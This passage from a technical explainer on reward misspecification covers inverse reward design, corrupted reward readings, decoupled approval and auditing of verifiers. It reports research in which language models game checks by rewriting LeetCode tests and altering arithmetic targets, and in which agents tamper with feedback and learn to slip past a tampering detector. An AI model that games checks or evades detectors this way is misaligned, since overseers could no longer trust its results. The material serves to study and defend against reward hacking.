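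Ratner and colleagues ran one study with 30 people on five gridworlds and another with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a given route. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them, and the resulting rewards had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Treating the single reward as evidence, as IRD does, improved it, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

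In further studies with five terrain types in total, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of those types. The two methods did about equally well when each map had two types or all five. People took longer on maps where few rewards produced the right route, but these maps led to lower regret because they revealed more about the true reward.

All participants saw the route they were meant to produce, so the studies did not test whether people know what they want. Ratner and colleagues also planned with average weights, which does not protect against terrain missing from every map.

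The independence assumption can make the robot overconfident. In the grass example, the written reward favours a weight of −3 over −1 by about 8.4 to 1. Five independent rewards of the same strength would raise this to about 41,000 to 1. But if the designer had copied her first reward four times, the evidence would still favour −3 by only 8.4 to 1.

### What the user has to specify

An IRD robot needs a prior, a set of features, a value of β and a record of the training environment. The lava table showed the effect of a poor prior. The other three inputs can also be flawed.

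If the features cannot express the true reward, no choice of weights will be correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. A linear reward on those values probably can't match what the designer wants. More evidence then makes the robot more confident in the best of the wrong candidates, as with the robot arm that had no term for distance to the table.

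Overestimating β has a similar effect. The probability that grass has a weight of −3 is 78 percent at β = 0.5, 89 percent at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 2. If the designer is less careful than the robot assumes, the robot will treat her accidental choices as intentional. If she is more careful, the robot will be needlessly uncertain and avoid harmless things. Doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as doubling β.

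A mistake in the record of the training environment can be worse. Suppose the map file contained the lava shortcut, but the designer never noticed it. Her reward sends the robot through the lava, and the robot assumes she intended this. With the same two candidates as before, it becomes 99.3 percent sure that lava is harmless. Leaving out an environment that she did consider is safer, because the robot then treats familiar terrain as unknown.

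### Priors that are neutral in only one environment

A user who knows nothing about lava might look for a neutral prior. A common choice gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that in some environments this prior makes certain policies more likely to be optimal than others.

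For example, suppose a robot in room 1 can stay there or move to room 2, where it can press either of two buttons indefinitely. If the rewards for staying and for each button are independent and uniform, each has a one-third chance of being the highest. A robot that barely discounts future reward therefore starts with a two-thirds probability that it should move to room 2.

Lazzati and Metelli propose a different prior, which limits the best long-run return and the loss from a single wrong action. Under this prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the environment for which they construct it. They prove a similar result for experts who act partly at random, if every action has at least a minimum probability and the limit on losses is high enough.

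The same prior can be biased in another environment. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor close to 1. In the original environment, both actions in state 1 keep the agent there, and each is equally likely to be best. In the new one, the second action moves the agent to state 2. They limit returns so that the better action's reward in state 1 and the reward in state 2 both lie between −1 and 1. For any positive limit on losses, staying and leaving are no longer equally likely to be optimal. If that limit allows the worse action's reward to be up to 2 lower, staying is best with probability one third and leaving with probability two thirds.

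The bias arises because the first action might be the worse one. Its average reward under the prior is −0.5, while the average in state 2 is 0. This made no difference in the original environment, where the agent never had to choose between the two states.

Lazzati and Metelli calculate the average reward under their prior for an expert who always acts optimally. After rescaling, the expert's action in each visited state gets a reward of 1, and any other action there gets 0. In states the expert didn't visit, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions, or 0.25 if there are four. A robot that plans with this average prefers an unvisited state to departing from the expert's action in a visited one, so a neutral prior does not make it cautious.

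### A wrong model of the person

Inferring a reward from anything a person does, including writing a reward, requires a model of how the person's behaviour depends on the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this inference under three standard models. In one, the person acts optimally, and in each of the other two, the person departs from optimal behaviour in a different regular way.

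Even with a correct model, behaviour usually identifies the reward only partially. On the training map above, any grass weight below −1.5 per cell makes the dirt route best. A perfectly rational person's choice of that route therefore shows that the grass weight is below −1.5, but not how far below.

The model will also be at least slightly wrong, because people do not behave like any of the standard models. For example, they discount the future differently and are sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each model to tolerate a given error. They cite experiments in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. They also cite a study in which a wrong assumption about the person's options was sometimes catastrophic.

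They object to measuring these errors by the numerical distance between two rewards. If two cells have true rewards of 0 and 0.01 and the robot infers 0.01 and 0, the error is tiny, but the robot chooses the worse cell. If it infers 0 and 100 instead, the error is enormous, but the robot still chooses correctly.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a wrong model hurts performance in one setting. Their method chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. The main theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features and the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. It also limits the number of demonstrations per round. After a warm-up phase that takes at most half the rounds, regret in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion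 to the total number of demonstrations.

In an environment outside that set, a further error may remain because no demonstration within the set could reveal some aspects of the reward, such as lava's weight in the first example. More demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce this error, but a better choice of environments can.

Villin and colleagues then suppose that the expert acts on slightly wrong weights, the same ones in every environment. Let ε be the largest regret of the expert's own behaviour under the true reward. With high probability, once the warm-up is complete,

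regret of the learned reward ≤ constant × (error that shrinks with more demonstrations + ε)

More demonstrations cannot remove ε, because they all reflect the same mistake. The result also covers an expert who is more or less random than the robot assumes, where the bound on ε grows with the square of the relative error in the assumed randomness.

"Slightly wrong" is a strict condition. The distance between the true and mistaken weights, counting only differences that demonstrations can reveal, can be at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where η is higher for less random experts, B limits the size of the features, and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. With the values in the paper's experiments (η = 20, B = 1 and H = 100), the limit is 1/202,000, while the weight vector can have a length of up to 1. A 10 percent error in the assumed randomness would break the condition unless the true weights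 were almost zero. The theorem therefore shows that the bias can persist, but it gives no limit on the damage from errors of a realistic size. The main experiments do not test such errors either, because their experts fit the model exactly.

### Means scored as ends

People can also reward something because it helps achieve what they want. Suppose one step at a charger gives a cleaning robot enough power for k steps of cleaning. The true reward is 1 for each cleaning step and 0 for charging. A person who scores the robot's actions gives 1 for each cleaning step, but also gives αk for charging, where α is the share of credit charging gets for the cleaning it makes possible.

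If the robot takes these scores as the true reward, staying at the charger earns αk per step, while charging and then cleaning earns an average of (k + αk)/(k + 1). Staying earns more whenever α is above 1/k. With k = 100, crediting charging with just over 1 percent of the later cleaning is enough to stop the robot from ever cleaning. Collecting more scores makes the robot more certain of the wrong reward, because the person scores charging the same way each time.

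IRD can sometimes avoid this mistake. Suppose k = 4 and a designer writes a reward of 4 for charging, then tests it in an environment where the charger works only once. The robot charges and cleans, as it would if charging were worth 0, so 0 and 4 both remain plausible values.

When the charger is unlimited, staying at it earns 4 per step under one candidate reward and 0 under the other. Alternating between charging and cleaning earns 1.6 and 0.8, so a risk-averse robot alternates. But if the robot's record of the test wrongly includes an unlimited charger, it will calculate that the written reward led to constant charging in the test, and infer that the designer probably wanted this behavior.

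## Checking the assumption with a second source of reward information

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, every reading of the shower's reward is faulty, because the agent cannot measure that reward from another room. The agent's readings may contradict an assumption, for example when too many states violate the Lipschitz condition, but they cannot confirm one, because whatever the true rewards are, some pattern of errors would produce the same readings.

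Moya and colleagues showed that the same limit applies to language models, in the case of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Without other information about correctness, a monitor that flags 90 percent of runs with accepted errors must also flag 90 percent of runs without them, even if it has access to the complete training record. No adjustment based on this record, including a penalty for departing from a reference policy, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A monitor that can do arithmetic may do much better in practice, but only because it adds its own information about correctness.

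### Readings from other states

Everitt and colleagues define a setting called decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. At each step, the agent receives a reading about the reward of a randomly chosen state. The reading is blank if the agent cannot learn about that state from its current one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all readings about other states are blank.

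The household robot could get such a reading by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Readings might also come from a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations, from stories about what people value, or from watching someone who knows the true reward.

In this setting, a state is corrupt if readings taken there may be wrong, whichever state they are about. Readings taken in any other state are right. The designers assume that at most q states are corrupt, and they may know that some states are safe. This setting suits a sensor that fails in the shower, because the fault doesn't affect readings taken in the kitchen.

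The two-state example from Everitt and colleagues, in which at most one state is corrupt, shows what the extra readings add. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of state 1 and state 2, in that order.

| | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled agent | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary agent | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

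If the true rewards were anything other than 0 and 1, both states would have to be corrupt, which the assumption rules out. The decoupled agent therefore knows both rewards.

It helps that the two sets of readings agree. If the decoupled agent read (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 1) in state 2, it would know that one state was corrupt but not which. In general, q + 1 matching readings from different states are enough to establish a reward, because at least one of them is right. The agent may need more readings to settle a disagreement.

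### When a majority vote is enough

Theorem 19 shows that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is right by assumption. Without a safe state, the agent takes a majority vote. If q = 3, it needs readings from seven states, because at least four of them are then right and agree. With six, three wrong readings could match and tie with the three right ones.

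The agent can sometimes use fewer states per vote if it identifies corrupt states and ignores them. For example, if at most three states are corrupt and a vote among seven exposes two of them, at most one corrupt state remains, so later votes need only three of the remaining states.

Collecting the readings takes time. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received every available reading in every state. Let D be the diameter, which is the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. Let |A| be the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Over 2D steps, the agent happens to choose the actions of the quickest route to a given state with probability 1/|A|^(2D), and those actions get it there at least half the time. It therefore reaches the state within 4D|A|^(2D) steps on average. The reading it needs comes up once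 in |S| visits, and there are |S|² combinations of a place and a reading, so

expected time ≤ 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³

With a diameter of 5, 4 actions and 25 states, this is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ steps, or ten years at 1,000 steps per second. An agent that knew the map and could stay in each state until it had received all 25 readings there would need only about 2,500 steps. The theorem shows that learning the true rewards is possible, but its method is far from practical.

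Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem. Theorem 20 states that, under the same conditions, the CR agent's average regret per step goes to zero as the run gets longer. The same agent did almost as badly as possible under Theorem 16, where it had only ordinary readings. The proof of Theorem 20 compares the CR agent with one that wanders until it knows the rewards and then uses a standard algorithm, whose regret over t steps grows roughly like √t. The CR agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so its regret, averaged over that prior, cannot be higher than the other agent's. Since the prior gives every world a positive probability, the CR agent's regret cannot keep growing in proportion to t in any of them.

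### Shared errors and misread actions

A majority vote does not help if all the readings share an error. If a supervisor wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot will hear this in every room, so all the readings will agree. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

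Random errors raise the same problem. Suppose seven raters each misjudge 20 percent of cases. The majority is wrong about 3 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but if they follow the same flawed instructions and make the same mistakes, it is wrong 20 percent of the time, which is no better than a single rater.

Watching a person act can mislead the agent too. Everitt and colleagues examine this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot and a person act together and the robot infers the reward from the person's actions. Their Example 21 has two states, which we can picture as rooms. The robot can go to either room, or it can wait and let the person's action influence where they go. In room 2, the robot always sees the person trying to stay, but half the time they end up in room 1. Two explanations fit:

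- The person prefers room 1 and tries to leave, which works half the time, but the robot misreads this action in room 2.
- The person prefers room 2 and tries to stay, which works half the time, and the robot reads the action correctly.

A robot that considers misreadings unlikely will conclude that the person prefers room 2. If the person prefers room 1, the robot stays in the wrong room permanently and has the highest possible regret. The person's actions in room 1 don't show which room they prefer, because those actions do not affect the chance of moving to room 2. All the evidence comes from one corrupt state, whereas Theorem 19 requires a safe state or three states to observe from.

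### Choosing which questions to ask

Trusted answers take a supervisor's time, so the agent has to choose its questions. Under the smoothness assumption, Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking about the state whose true reward would reduce their regret bound most, but they did not test this. The bound adds up the gaps between the upper and lower reward bounds along the agent's route, so a state with a gap of 1 that the agent visits five times per run adds more to the bound than a state with a gap of 3 that it visits once.

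This rule relies on the smoothness assumption and does little to test it. In the seven-cell row with the gradually growing error, the detection algorithm finds no corrupt states, so every gap is zero and the rule selects no questions. One question about cell 7 would reveal that its true reward is 0, not 4. Designers should therefore reserve some questions for states that the algorithm does not flag as corrupt, especially those where the agent plans to spend its time.

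*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose questions for a system that infers the true reward from rewards a designer has selected. In its example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until her assistant picks the right flight from a training list, without noticing that she has forgotten about overnight flights. Her reward shows which flight on the list she likes best, but not how she ranks the others. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore layovers, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

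The method looks for the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The subtraction screens out questions that Alice would answer more or less at random. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so the method builds each question one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In tests, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

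Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flights with 20 features and on a ten-by-ten grid, with 20 questions per experiment and 100 new environments for evaluation. Letting the designer choose from all possible rewards, as ordinary inverse reward design does, taught the system more at first. Questions that offered fewer rewards led to lower regret after about five answers, because they also showed how the designer ranked the inferior rewards. In one experiment, the true reward included products of features, but the system considered only weighted sums of features. The system became confident but still had high regret in new environments.

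A robot cannot learn about lava from questions about maps that have none. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore asks each question in several environments, adds new environments in batches, and has the robot plan cautiously in the meantime. On 12-by-12 grids, the robot identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. With a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When each batch introduced new features, it needed about 40 answers.

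Cautious planning roughly halved the variance in reward while the robot was very uncertain, but it also made the robot stay near the start and ignore good routes. The method needs a separate answer for each environment. When Liampas used one answer for a whole batch of environments, the robot's beliefs did not settle on any reward function.

In both papers, a program answered the questions, and the true reward was normally among the candidates. The experiments therefore show how quickly questions can narrow down a correct prior, but they provide little evidence that the same questions would reveal that a prior is wrong.

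### When the agent can tamper with the answers

A supervisor's answers are of little use if the agent can change them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. Usually the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that inflates its own recorded score is reinforced. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and applies that score only to the action it asked about.

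Suppose working deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the system records. An ordinary agent sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time sees an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. The difference is still the correct 1, because tampering raises both averages by 5.

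Uesato and colleagues proved that this works whenever the error adds the same amount for every question. They tested it in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. The next table includes a comparison agent that received true rewards directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
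|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek out opportunities to tamper, although it may take those it comes across. Decoupling then cut tampering by more than half. The agent with true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental.

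A learned classifier used to check a reward can fail when an agent trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples, and it caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had done so learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Decoupled approval has its own limits. In the experiments, the approval came from a network trained on true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. The guarantee fails if taking an action raises the approval score only for questions about that same action. A judge that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" makes this kind of error, because it would approve such an answer whatever the agent had done.

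### Auditing a verifier during training

Developers of language models may have a reliable check, such as a full test suite, that takes too much computation to run on every answer. An audit applies this check to some of the answers accepted by the verifier that uses less computation. Each result rules out every hypothesis about correctness that is inconsistent with it, which is how audits avoid the limits that Moya and colleagues proved. Moya and colleagues also show that a correction based on audits can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers at the same time, provided it outweighs the push towards errors from the verifier's rewards.

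In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigate which answers to audit during GRPO training. They start with two small models that already cheat in about a quarter of their answers. Qwen3-4B learned to replace the tests for LeetCode programming problems with its own, and Qwen2.5-3B learned to change the target number in an arithmetic puzzle. Li and colleagues then train each model for 40 more steps, audit roughly a third of the accepted answers, and penalise any cheating they find.

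In a group of 16 answers, a cheating answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.56 if it is one of 12 accepted. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. The table shows how often the model cheated on LeetCode in the last ten steps.

| Accepted answers audited | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| One third, random answers | 46–56% |
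| One third, random groups | 36–52% |
| One third, fewest accepted first | Near 0% |
| One fifth, fewest accepted first | 0.1–0.3% |
| One tenth, fewest accepted first | 40–45% |

The size of the penalty also mattered. At each step of another test, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers. When a caught answer received 0.5, the normal reward for a failure, 46 percent of answers still involved cheating at the end. When it received −2.5, almost none did. If all the accepted answers in a group involve cheating, the normal failure reward only removes their advantage, while the larger penalty reverses it.

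The main measure of cheating counted only answers that failed the real tests, so it missed some bad behaviour. With random group audits, 84 to 95 percent of late answers contained tests the model had written for itself, although many of those answers were correct. Neither the cheating measure nor the correctness measure showed that answers had become much longer in some runs. Li and colleagues also assume that the reliable check makes no mistakes, and warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots in the check.

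Targeted audits are good for correcting a model but give a biased estimate of how often the verifier is wrong. In the first five steps, they found cheating in 55 to 63 percent of audited answers, compared with 44 to 46 percent for random groups. To test an assumed error rate, designers need a random sample.

An audit can also miss an exploit by testing for the wrong ones. *HERALD* (2026) examines a reward for systems that search a collection of documents and cite what they find. On 593 questions, the reward never favoured citing a document that did not exist, or skipping a search while giving the same answer, though the paper concludes that the true rate could be as high as 0.50 percent. The reward did favour citing a real document that the system had never retrieved on about 4 to 5 percent of questions, and on 7 to 8 percent with the worst-case choice of document.

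*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find unknown exploits and another to recognise them. The auditing model examines the reward model's internal representations, because honest and exploitative answers can receive equally high rewards. An answer looks suspicious if it receives a higher reward than the answer people preferred and differs from it in an unusual direction. An exploit that resembles what people usually prefer could therefore go undetected.

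### A procedure for testing each assumption

1. Before training, state the assumption precisely enough for a measurement to contradict it. This means choosing q, the distance between states, C or the error rates.
2. Find a trusted source whose errors have a different cause from those of the reward signal.
3. Check a random sample of states, readings or answers, including some that appear sound.
4. Repeat the check during and after training on the states the agent now visits or the answers it now gives, since training may have led it to errors that were rare at first.
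5. Use any remaining checks where an error would cost the most.

The next table lists what to measure for each assumption.

| Assumption | Trusted measurement | Result that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| At most q states are corrupt | True rewards of random states | More than q errors, or a share of errors well above the assumed one |
| True rewards are smooth and errors isolated | True rewards of nearby states, including some the algorithm considers sound | Two true rewards that differ by more than the distance between the states, or a false reading the algorithm missed |
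| The total error is at most C | True rewards for a random sample of readings throughout the run | An estimated total well above C |
| Errors are random, with known rates | Correct labels for random accepted and rejected answers, by type of answer and stage of training | Rates that differ from the assumed ones, vary between types or change during training by more than chance would explain |
| The designer wrote a sensible reward | Her judgement of the behaviour it produces in each training environment | She rejects the behaviour, or never considered part of the environment |

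The sample size limits what designers can conclude from a check. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of states are corrupt, they need about 300 random checks without an error. To estimate a corruption budget, they can scale up from the sample. If the errors in a random 1 percent of readings add up to 20, the total is probably around 2,000. That estimate is unreliable if a few very large errors make up most of the total, because a small sample will probably miss them.
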